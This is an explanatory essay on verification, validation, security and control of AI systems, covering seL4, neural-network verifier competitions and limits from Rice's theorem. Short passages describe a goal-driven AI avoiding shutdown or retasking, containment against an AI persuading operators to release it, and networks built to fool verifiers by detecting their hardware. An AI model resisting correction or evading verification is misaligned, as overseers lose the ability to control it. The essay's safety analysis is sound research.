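# Verification, Validation, Security and Control as Four Questions about Robust AI Systems

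## Where the four questions come from

Verification, validation, security and control are four headings for research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set them out in 2015, one for each way a system can fail. The system may not meet its requirements (verification), the requirements may be wrong (validation), someone may manipulate the system (security), or people may be unable to correct it once it runs (control). Verification and validation come from software engineering and are decades older than the AI research that borrowed them. Barry Boehm, of the American company TRW, phrased them as the two questions that engineers still learn: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

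### Boehm's two questions

The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, on GlobalSpec, credits the pair of questions to Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. He had given a conference paper with almost the same title, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, in 1979. Both titles refer to documents that exist before the program does, which fits the present tense of the questions, since engineers should ask them while they build.

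Boehm's survey of the field, *Software Engineering* (1979), gives reasons for treating verification and validation as separate questions. He argued that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has not met the engineer's full responsibility, because the specification may describe something nobody needs. One order-processing project did what he called a beautiful job of structured programming, but the team had spent too little effort on what the system as a whole was for, and the result was more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the clumsy manual process before it. Requirements also change during development, by 25% on the average project at one IBM software organisation. And a requirement can be too vague for anyone to show that a program meets it; Boehm quoted a 1961 warning about the clause "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic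 presented to it."

A *requirement* is a stated property that the system's behaviour must have. An *assumption* is a stated condition on the environment under which the designers claim that the requirement holds. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its requirement. *Validation* means showing that the requirement and the assumptions are right for the intended use. Together, verification and validation should produce *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system has the properties its makers claim.

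The word "others" matters in that last definition. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of NASA's Space Shuttle software published by the National Academies Press, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The checkers did not build the system, they decide for themselves what to test, and the builders do not control the checkers' budget. The review committee warned that a checking team embedded with the developers may approve a faulty group decision without realizing it.

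### The letter, the article and the survey draft

The four headings first circulated with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, whose president is Tegmark, supports research on making AI robust and beneficial. The short letter recommends more such research and states the aim: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and three co-founders of DeepMind signed it.

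The four headings appear in the document attached to the letter, not in the letter itself. That document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is dated 23 January 2015, though the institute's website now dates the letter to October of that year. The three drafted it with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a revised text under the same title in the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine* and reported nearly 7,000 signatures on the letter. A later version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), gives the number as over 8,000, and the institute's page now shows 11,251. The signatories endorsed a call for research, so their signatures are not evidence that the field divides into exactly these four parts.

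Much of the article covers other topics. Its short-term priorities start with AI's economic effects, followed by law and ethics. The four headings make up the third priority, computer science research for robust AI. Russell and colleagues define them as follows.

| Heading | What the research should find out | Question attached |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | How to prove that a system has the formal properties its designers want | "Did I build the system right?" |
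| Validity | How to make sure that meeting the formal requirements does not leave a system with unwanted consequences or unwanted ways of behaving | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | How to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties | None |
| Control | How to enable meaningful human control over an AI system once it is operating | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

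Security is the only one of the four with a definition but no question. People at the Future of Life Institute compiled a longer draft, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly for prospective grant applicants. Its table of contents adds a question for security, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", but its list of definitions still has none. The new question is narrower than the definition. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign to mislead a car's camera has manipulated the car without gaining access to any part of it. Only the definition covers this case, so it is the better guide to what counts as security.

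### The form of a verification theorem

In their discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues write down the form that any verification theorem about an AI system takes: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Spelled out for a system S:

for every environment E, φ(E) ⇒ ψ(behaviour of S in E)

The theorem applies only to environments in which φ is true. This is a minor limitation for ordinary software, because engineers define correctness relative to a machine whose workings they know. The paper calls the environment perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI systems. A robot or a car operates in surroundings that its designers know only partly at best, so φ has to include far more assumptions.

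An automatic emergency brake makes this concrete. Suppose its designers assume the following as φ: the car travels at no more than 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the road and tyres allow a deceleration of at least 7 m/s², and the sensor reports every stationary vehicle by the time it is 20 metres ahead and reports nothing that is not there. The requirement ψ is that the car stops before it touches a stationary vehicle. If the system applies full braking within a delay t of the sensor's report, the car travels at most

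d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With t = 0.3 seconds this comes to 4.2 + 13.8 = 18 metres, which is less than 20, so the theorem holds. What remains is to show that the real software and brakes keep to 0.3 seconds.

A verification failure is a case in which φ is true but ψ is false, which means the engineers built the product wrong. For example, the processor might occasionally be busy with another task, so that the brakes engage after 0.6 seconds. The car then needs about 22 metres to stop and hits the vehicle, even though the road is good, the speed is permitted and the sensor is perfect.

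Validation failures leave the theorem intact. Russell and colleagues distinguish several routes to them, and the brake can illustrate each:

- φ is false and ψ fails with it. On ice that allows only 1.5 m/s² the car needs almost 70 metres.
- φ is false, the system satisfies ψ anyway, and the harm comes from its doing so. The sensor mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped lorry. The car brakes hard on an empty road, touches no stationary vehicle, and the driver behind runs into it.
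- ψ is wrong in itself. The requirement mentions vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out. (The authors' own example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal.)

Another theorem cannot close this gap, at least not in any straightforward way. Proving that satisfying ψ leads to good behaviour would first require a formal definition of "good", and according to the paper, nobody has supplied one separately from ψ. The paper also includes a common observation among people who verify software, that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

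Security failures can affect the formula at two points. An attacker with a transmitter can deliberately make φ false by hiding the vehicle ahead from the sensor. Or the attacker can replace the braking software, and then the theorem is about a program that the car no longer runs. The first attack is logically the same as the ice, but engineers have to reason about it differently, because they can estimate how often ice occurs, whereas an attacker looks for the moment when the assumption fails. Russell and colleagues also point out that verified software cannot remove every security flaw, since verification is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification.

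The question of control, which has no place in the formula, is what people can still do once something has gone wrong in S, φ or ψ. For example, can the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and can the manufacturer withdraw the faulty software from cars already on the road? Designers could add the driver's override to ψ as another requirement and verify it like the rest. But the driver would need the override most when φ has failed, and a theorem of this form gives no guarantee in that case. This is a good reason to keep control as a separate question, though it is harder to say how cleanly the four questions separate in general.

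### What the 2015 authors changed

Boehm would have recognised the first two questions, but their definitions differ somewhat from his. The 2015 article defines verification as methods that yield high confidence that a system will satisfy "a set of formal constraints", and its short definition is stronger because it refers to proof. Engineers use the term more broadly. Boehm's 1979 survey groups proofs and tests together under verification and validation, and reports a comparison of several methods on programs containing 28 errors, in which path testing found 18 and branch testing found 6. Boehm also cautioned that a formal proof gives "considerably less than a full guarantee" of correctness, and cited an analysis of errors in published proofs.

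Later engineering sources allow verification to include testing. Under the standard from IEEE (2004), the engineers' professional body, verification and validation determine whether the products of each development activity meet that activity's requirements and whether the software satisfies its intended use. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a presentation to systems engineers, phrases verification as a question about testing: "Did you test what you were supposed to test?" The National Academies committee considers anyone who performs a test to be doing verification and validation, and reports that practitioners do not try to separate the two. The textbook by Pezze and Young defines verification as checking consistency between descriptions at adjacent levels of detail, and between those descriptions and the code, but does not specify a method.

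The narrow sense of "verification" was in use before Russell and colleagues adopted it. Slides from a 2009 course at Harvey Mudd College reserve the word for formal techniques, though they note that the terminology is not standardised. Not everyone around the 2015 document thought proof was the best approach. The survey draft allows that software engineering methods and standards may be the best route to high confidence in large, complex AI systems. It also raises the possibility that formal verification would be best in the long run but prohibitively expensive for the teams closest to building a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. In that case, it suggests, researchers should find out which bugs are most hazardous, for instance those that stay dormant during ordinary testing or vanish whenever a programmer tries to observe them.

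Here, "verification" has the broader sense of showing by proof, analysis or test that a system meets its stated requirement. "Formal verification" is the part that uses mathematical proof. If "verification" covered only such proofs, a thousand braking tests on a wet track would belong under none of the four headings, which seems a flaw in a scheme meant to organise work on robust systems.

The change to validation is less obvious. The 2015 article calls it "validity", a property of the system, whereas engineers use "validation", the name of an activity. More importantly, the older sources judge a system by what its users or operators need, which the committee calls "operational goals". Russell and colleagues judge it by whether it is beneficial to society. The two standards give different results whenever a customer gets exactly what the customer wanted at other people's expense. Boehm had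 already moved partway toward the broader standard by counting the social implications of computer systems as part of the software engineer's job.

### Short-term and long-term readings

The article goes through the four headings twice, first for the kinds of systems then in use or close to it, and then for a frequently discussed long-term goal, systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of such systems is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a non-negligible probability of loss is enough to justify home insurance. They did not claim that such systems were likely.

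Verification and validity keep their meaning on the second pass but cover harder cases. Verification must now handle systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times over. Results descended from Gödel's incompleteness theorem block the obvious approach, in which each version proves its successor sound, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove a similar system sound in that way without becoming inconsistent. For validity, ψ would have to cover almost everything people care about. The paper gives the example of a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that encompasses a whole body of law, which is hard because law relies on humans to interpret it case by case. It suggests research on systems that learn what people value, for example by observing what people do.

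Security changes more between the short-term and long-term parts. The short-term part covers ordinary threats: exploitable bugs, malware, intruders and attacks between states. The long-term part adds "containers", restricted environments for AI systems that might behave badly if they ran freely, and discusses defending against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside. The threat may now be the AI system itself, which fits poorly with a definition written about unauthorised parties. Long-term security also serves partly as a backup for the other headings, since Russell and colleagues recommend containers in particular for the case in which researchers have not solved validity and control. The survey draft proposes keeping extra safeguards during study and testing even if those problems seemed solved. It lists software and hardware barriers, tripwires that trigger a shutdown,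 and measures to stop an AI system from persuading its operators to let it out, such as requiring two people to authorise critical decisions.

Control widens in a similar way. In the short-term part of the article, it mostly concerns vehicles and weapons, and the problem is how to divide control between person and machine: whether a human must approve each action or only supervise, when a car should hand the wheel back, and which decisions most deserve a person's attention. In the long-term part, the problem is what the system is trying to do. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a new task, since either would stop it from finishing. The article calls systems without this tendency "corrigible". An emergency brake can leave the driver too little time to react, but it isn't designed to pursue a goal that overriding it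 would threaten, and the short-term part could take that for granted.

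## Verifying that a system meets its requirement

A formal proof about software covers every input and sequence of events that its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. Russell and colleagues gave the seL4 kernel as an example of how far such proofs had come. A kernel is the innermost layer of an operating system. It controls access to the processor and memory and isolates running programs from one another.

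### What the seL4 proofs deliver

The seL4 developers specified the kernel's behaviour in formal logic and wrote the kernel in C. They then proved, using software that checks every step of the proof, that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. This property, called *functional correctness*, is much stronger than freedom from crashes, and it also rules out common kinds of bugs, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks.

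The original proof stopped at the C code. *seL4* assumes that the compiler, the program that translates C into binary instructions for the processor, is correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, proved that the binary code implements the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler on the processors this proof covers. For some configurations, security theorems also show that an application running on the kernel cannot change data without authorisation, interfere with other applications' access to resources, or learn their information without permission.

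The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team finished the proof of functional correctness in 2009. The theorem rules such defects out, so the defects found elsewhere are more informative. Developers found some in configurations that nobody had verified, such as the one for several processor cores, and small ones in every kind of unverified code that the verified configurations still contain. Another verified program, the CompCert compiler, provides outside evidence. Researchers tested it with randomly generated programs for about six years of processor time and found none of the middle-stage bugs that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

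seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* spells out what φ contains for these theorems. The main items are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the secrecy theorem only, information travels through no channels other than those in the model. The developers know this to be false, because a program can also infer secrets from how long operations take.

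The specification needs checking too. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* says that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The seL4 developers therefore test even verified code to find out whether the specification describes the kernel they intended, which is validation in Boehm's terms.

### Why a trained network has nothing similar to prove

An image classifier has no counterpart to the seL4 specification. Engineers train a neural network because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A training algorithm adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The trained network is a precise mathematical function, but it contains no description of a pedestrian that a person could compare with a requirement. The examples cannot serve as the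 specification either, since they give the right answer only for the images they contain.

Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most common is *local robustness*. They take one image that the network labels correctly and try to show that changing each pixel's value by up to ε never changes the label. Here φ describes the permitted changes, and ψ is the condition that the label stays the same. More general properties are possible when each input has a meaning of its own. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions, has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Its ten properties can refer to those quantities directly.

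To specify richer properties of images, researchers sometimes make a second network part of the specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance and another estimates the distance from each image. The requirement is that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. A proof of this shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about the image.

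### Bounds and cases

Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. A very common one is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. *Bound propagation* checks this by carrying whole ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Trying a million individual inputs would not prove that the requirement holds, because there are always more inputs between them.

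The simplest version uses intervals. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, as does the second. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is true but too loose to prove the requirement. The bound is loose because the interval method treats the two units as independent, although they can never both output 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

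- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

In this example, better bounds would have made the split unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that connects the function's values at the two ends. Using this line for both units gives

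y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which could not happen with intervals, because an interval is only two numbers with no record of which inputs they came from. Several leading tools use linear bounds of this kind, including α,β-CROWN, which adjusts its bounds step by step to make them as tight as it can (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). But a straight line cannot follow the bend in a ReLU. At z = 0 the line above gives 0.5 where the true value is 0, and over many layers such errors accumulate until the final bound is useless.

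*Branch and bound* combines the two techniques. The verifier first bounds the output over all permitted inputs. If the bound satisfies the requirement, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the verifier can search for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part. It stops when it finds a counterexample or has proved the requirement for every part.

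Splitting can produce too many cases to check. A ReLU unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative, and a split on an undecided unit turns one case into two. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, which is about a thousand for 10 units and about a billion for 30. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so in principle there could be around 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice there are rarely that many. In the small network above, the sign of x₁ − x₂ settles both units at once, so two cases are enough rather than four. In larger networks, good bounds settle many cases before the verifier has to split them.

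Probably no verifier can be fast on every network, though. One of the competition's benchmarks encodes logical puzzles (3-SAT formulas) as ReLU networks that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method can do. Difficulty can also depend on how a network is written. The program Relusplitter converts a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

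### Sound and complete verifiers

A *sound* verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A *complete* verifier always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete: on the small network they yield the bound 2, which leaves the question open. Adding branch and bound can make the method complete for ReLU networks, because the number of cases is finite. (For programs in general, no verifier can be both sound and complete.)

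Users of a complete verifier may not get the benefit of completeness. According to the description of NeVer2 in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a time limit is enough to make the tool's complete algorithm incomplete. This is mostly an inconvenience, since the user at least learns that the question is still open. Unsoundness is worse, because the user mistakes an invalid proof for a valid one.

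Some tools give up soundness in exchange for speed or scale. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from a sample of inputs, so the true range may be wider. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v offer an additional method that gives probabilistic guarantees, and techniques that certify robustness by adding random noise to the input give guarantees of the same kind. Such results can be useful evidence, but they are closer to test results than to the seL4 theorems.

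### What the tools managed in 2026

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 *instances*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it gives no answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. On one benchmark, NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, solved 963 of 1,080 instances correctly, but 86 penalties wiped out all the points it had earned. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

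α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and received one penalty. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances and no penalties. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It still solved 1,551 instances, so nearly half did not require branch and bound.

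The following table shows some of the benchmarks in order of network size.

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Parameters | Instances | Share that α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| ViT | Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 80% |
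| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds.

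In this table, size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet-16, by far the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The choice of instances partly explains this. The VGGNet-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and tools had an average of 20 minutes for each. For ViT they had 100 seconds, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that were easy to verify or easy to attack. Transformers also contain nonlinear functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound.

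For the same reason, 93.8% does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. Many designers also filter their instances for difficulty, which pushes the figure down. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran a less selective test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, only 5% ran out of time.

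However, a verifier that finishes may well show that a system fails its requirement. Kaulen's six classifiers came from a training method designed to make networks provably robust. One of them labels 57.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, but the verifier could prove the label both correct and robust for only 34.6% at the larger of the two ε values he used for that image set (8/255 of the brightness range). On the traffic-sign benchmark, no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances, and every answer the tools gave was a counterexample.

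### The distance to frontier models

AI companies mostly keep the sizes of the most capable models secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is about 1,270 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over two million times as many as the larger of the two ViT networks. The ViT comparison is fairer because large language models are also transformers. The ViT designers had to simplify their networks for the benchmark, using only two or three layers in each and an easier substitute for one standard component.

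Faster verifiers would close only part of this gap, because someone also has to state the property to be proved. The safeNLP benchmark shows how hard that is for language, even with tiny networks. One of its two networks classifies medical questions to a chatbot. The designers take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning, and use a language model to convert each one into 30 numbers, which define a point. They then draw the smallest box that contains all the points and ask the verifier to prove that every point in the box gets the same classification. A rewording that falls outside the box has no guarantee, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that does the conversion. No benchmark in the competition states a property such as "the chatbot gives no harmful medical advice", and it isn't clear how to write one.

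### Real arithmetic and floating point

The calculations for the small network treated x₁ and x₂ as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest after each operation. In the 32-bit format common for neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore change the result, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

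Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. First, the verifier itself calculates in floating point, so it may round an upper bound of 1.50000001 down to 1.5 and report a false property as proved. Some tools avoid this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Second, even a flawless proof about a network that computes with real numbers doesn't exactly describe the deployed network, which rounds its results. PyRAT is one of the tools designed to account for rounding. Its developers claimed floating-point soundness in 2025, when they entered it in a competition on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 they entered it on a machine with one, and their description now limits the claim to ordinary processors.

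The competition had to deal with this problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose the requirement for the small network were y ≤ 1, which is true but leaves no margin. One tool could have submitted x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0, which is just outside the permitted inputs and gives y = 1.00001. Another could have proved that y ≤ 1, and in principle both answers would have counted as correct.

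Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the recomputed output violates the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof also keep theirs, even though the answers contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds, so a borderline counterexample might fail or succeed with different software.

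The rule also does not check proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This makes one result from 2026 hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the ViT benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the images with known counterexamples. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that another tool, Marabou, was giving unsound answers on the ViT networks. ACT's 200 proofs therefore need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

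Checkable proofs would be the best remedy. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose designers kept the part that users have to trust as small as possible, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. Most neural network verifiers give only a verdict. The need for checkable proofs is growing, since the developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck made no known errors in the competition, but a proof that a simple program could check would be much better evidence than a clean record. The organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal.

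Even checkable proofs about real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently depending on what they detect. These networks misled every verifier tested. An ordinary network would not contain such a detector, but someone could add one to get a harmful network past a verifier. It seems sensible to treat the hardware and numerical software as part of φ, and to require a margin in ψ larger than any rounding error they could cause.

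### Combining proofs about parts

A whole car is too complex for a neural network verifier to handle, so any proof about the car has to be built from proofs about its parts. Russell and colleagues recommended a "componentized architecture", in which designers establish guarantees for individual components and combine those guarantees according to how the components connect. They said researchers lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing such designs.

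Suppose component A satisfies φ_A ⇒ ψ_A and component B, which receives A's output, satisfies φ_B ⇒ ψ_B. If ψ_A implies φ_B, so that A guarantees everything assumed in B's proof, then φ_A is enough to guarantee ψ_B.

The emergency brake from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. Its designers allowed 0.3 seconds between the sensor's report and full braking. Suppose one team proves that the software sends the braking command within 0.1 seconds of the report, and another proves that the brakes engage fully within 0.2 seconds of receiving it. These add up to exactly 0.3 seconds. But if the command takes another 0.2 seconds to travel across the car's internal network, the car needs almost 21 metres to stop and hits the vehicle 20 metres ahead. Both theorems are still true, but neither covers the delay at the interface between the software and the brakes.

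Components must also be unable to affect each other except through the interface. If a fault in the music player can overwrite the braking software, a proof about the braking software provides little assurance. A verified kernel helps because the seL4 theorems guarantee this isolation if developers configure the system correctly. For example, they must not give isolated components write access to each other. The project also partly addresses configuration mistakes. In some configurations, developers can describe the intended access rights in a formal language, and a verified program sets up the system to match.

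Learned components make the interface harder to specify. The brake's proof assumes a sensor that never misses a stationary vehicle, and local robustness around a few hundred images falls far short of establishing that. One response is to give a simpler component final control. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear store under the supervision of a small controller with three modes. The controller slows the robot when radiation exceeds one threshold and halts it at a higher one, whatever the navigation software requests. It is small enough for a program to check every reachable state in a model of it. The guarantee still depends on the radiation sensor, so the paper proposes monitors that would detect a violated assumption during operation and reopen the claims that rest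 on it.

Another response is to combine the learned component with a model of its surroundings and verify the two together. One of the 2026 benchmarks joins a network that controls a small drone to a second network that imitates how the drone moves, and the task is to determine whether the drone stays stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80 instances. Unlike checks of robustness around single images, these results cover how the controller and drone behave together. But they apply to the real drone only if the second network imitates its movement closely enough.

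## What proof and testing cannot show

The proofs about seL4 and the small drone each concern one system that researchers chose in advance. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, asked whether an automated procedure could check AI agents in general, and concluded that none can. He objected to the "language of certainty" in writing about AI risk, citing "ensure" and "prove" in the 2015 agenda among other examples. The Future of Life Institute partly funded his work.

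### Jilk's argument

The argument runs as follows:

- An agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action y and then receives a percept x, an input from its surroundings. The record so far, y₁x₁y₂x₂…, is its *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for each history.
- A standard of conduct is a set G of histories that count as Good. Some histories are in G and some are not. G is also *viable*: the empty history is Good, and for every Good history and every next percept, some action keeps the history Good.
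- An agent passes verification if, after any Good history, its policy picks an action that keeps the history Good, whatever percept comes next.
- Some policies pass and others fail.
- By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it passes.

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of having at most 100 states, which an algorithm can easily check.

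The theorem holds because a question about a program's behaviour can contain almost any other question. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever opens the safe would settle the conjecture. It would also settle whether any other computation ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

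Running a program can prove that it is unsafe, but for programs like the Goldbach one, no run is long enough to prove that it is safe. Pérez-Acle's tests still permitted the Goldbach program after a million steps. At step 1,001, they caught a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million.

### A gap in the proof

Jilk's theorem is not quite true as he states it. The agent must act before it sees the next percept, but viability lets the Good action depend on that percept. Suppose the agent calls heads or tails, a coin then lands, and a history is Good if every call was right. However the coin lands, one of the calls would have been right, so G is viable. But no policy can guarantee a correct call, so every agent fails verification, and an algorithm that always answers "no" is always correct. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that an algorithm could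 compute a policy that passes. Rice's theorem applies only if this is true.

The proof works if two conditions are added. An algorithm must be able to tell whether any given history is Good, and the last percept must not affect whether it is. An agent can then try actions one at a time until it finds one that keeps the history Good, so at least one computable policy passes. Another can easily be constructed that fails, so Rice's theorem applies. Jilk defines the condition about the last percept, which he calls *consequence-independence*, but leaves it out of the theorem. The corrected theorem covers rules about what an agent does, so most of his argument still holds.

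### One program, a finite machine and the answer "unknown"

However, the repaired theorem rules out only a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers need an answer only for the program they intend to use, and they can write that program with a proof in mind, as the seL4 team did. Jilk agrees that such proofs are possible and gives the trivial example of an agent that never acts. He objects that they take too much work, because developers would need a new proof for every revision of the code. For a system that learns, the proof would also have to cover every history it could learn from. I think this is the right way to describe the difficulty, but better tools could reduce the work.

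Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A network that takes a fixed number of 32-bit values has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. Similarly, a computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and if it runs without outside input, it will loop forever once it returns to an earlier state.

These checks can still take impossibly long. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers before the program's time limit, its answer is wrong. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take about as long on some programs as running them to the limit would. With 300 bits of memory, which is under 40 bytes, the limit could be around 10⁹⁰ steps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a related result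 by Agarwal for feed-forward networks, which pass data straight from input to output. Checking a non-trivial alignment property over all their inputs is NP-hard, so in the worst case it is at least as difficult as the logical puzzles in the verification competition.

A verifier that may answer "unknown" avoids both problems. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system, admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. It rejects everything else, including some safe programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a verifier must either miss some genuine guarantees or issue false ones. Sound verifiers already miss some genuine guarantees to avoid issuing false ones, and rejecting a safe program does no harm if its developers can write another that is easier to check.

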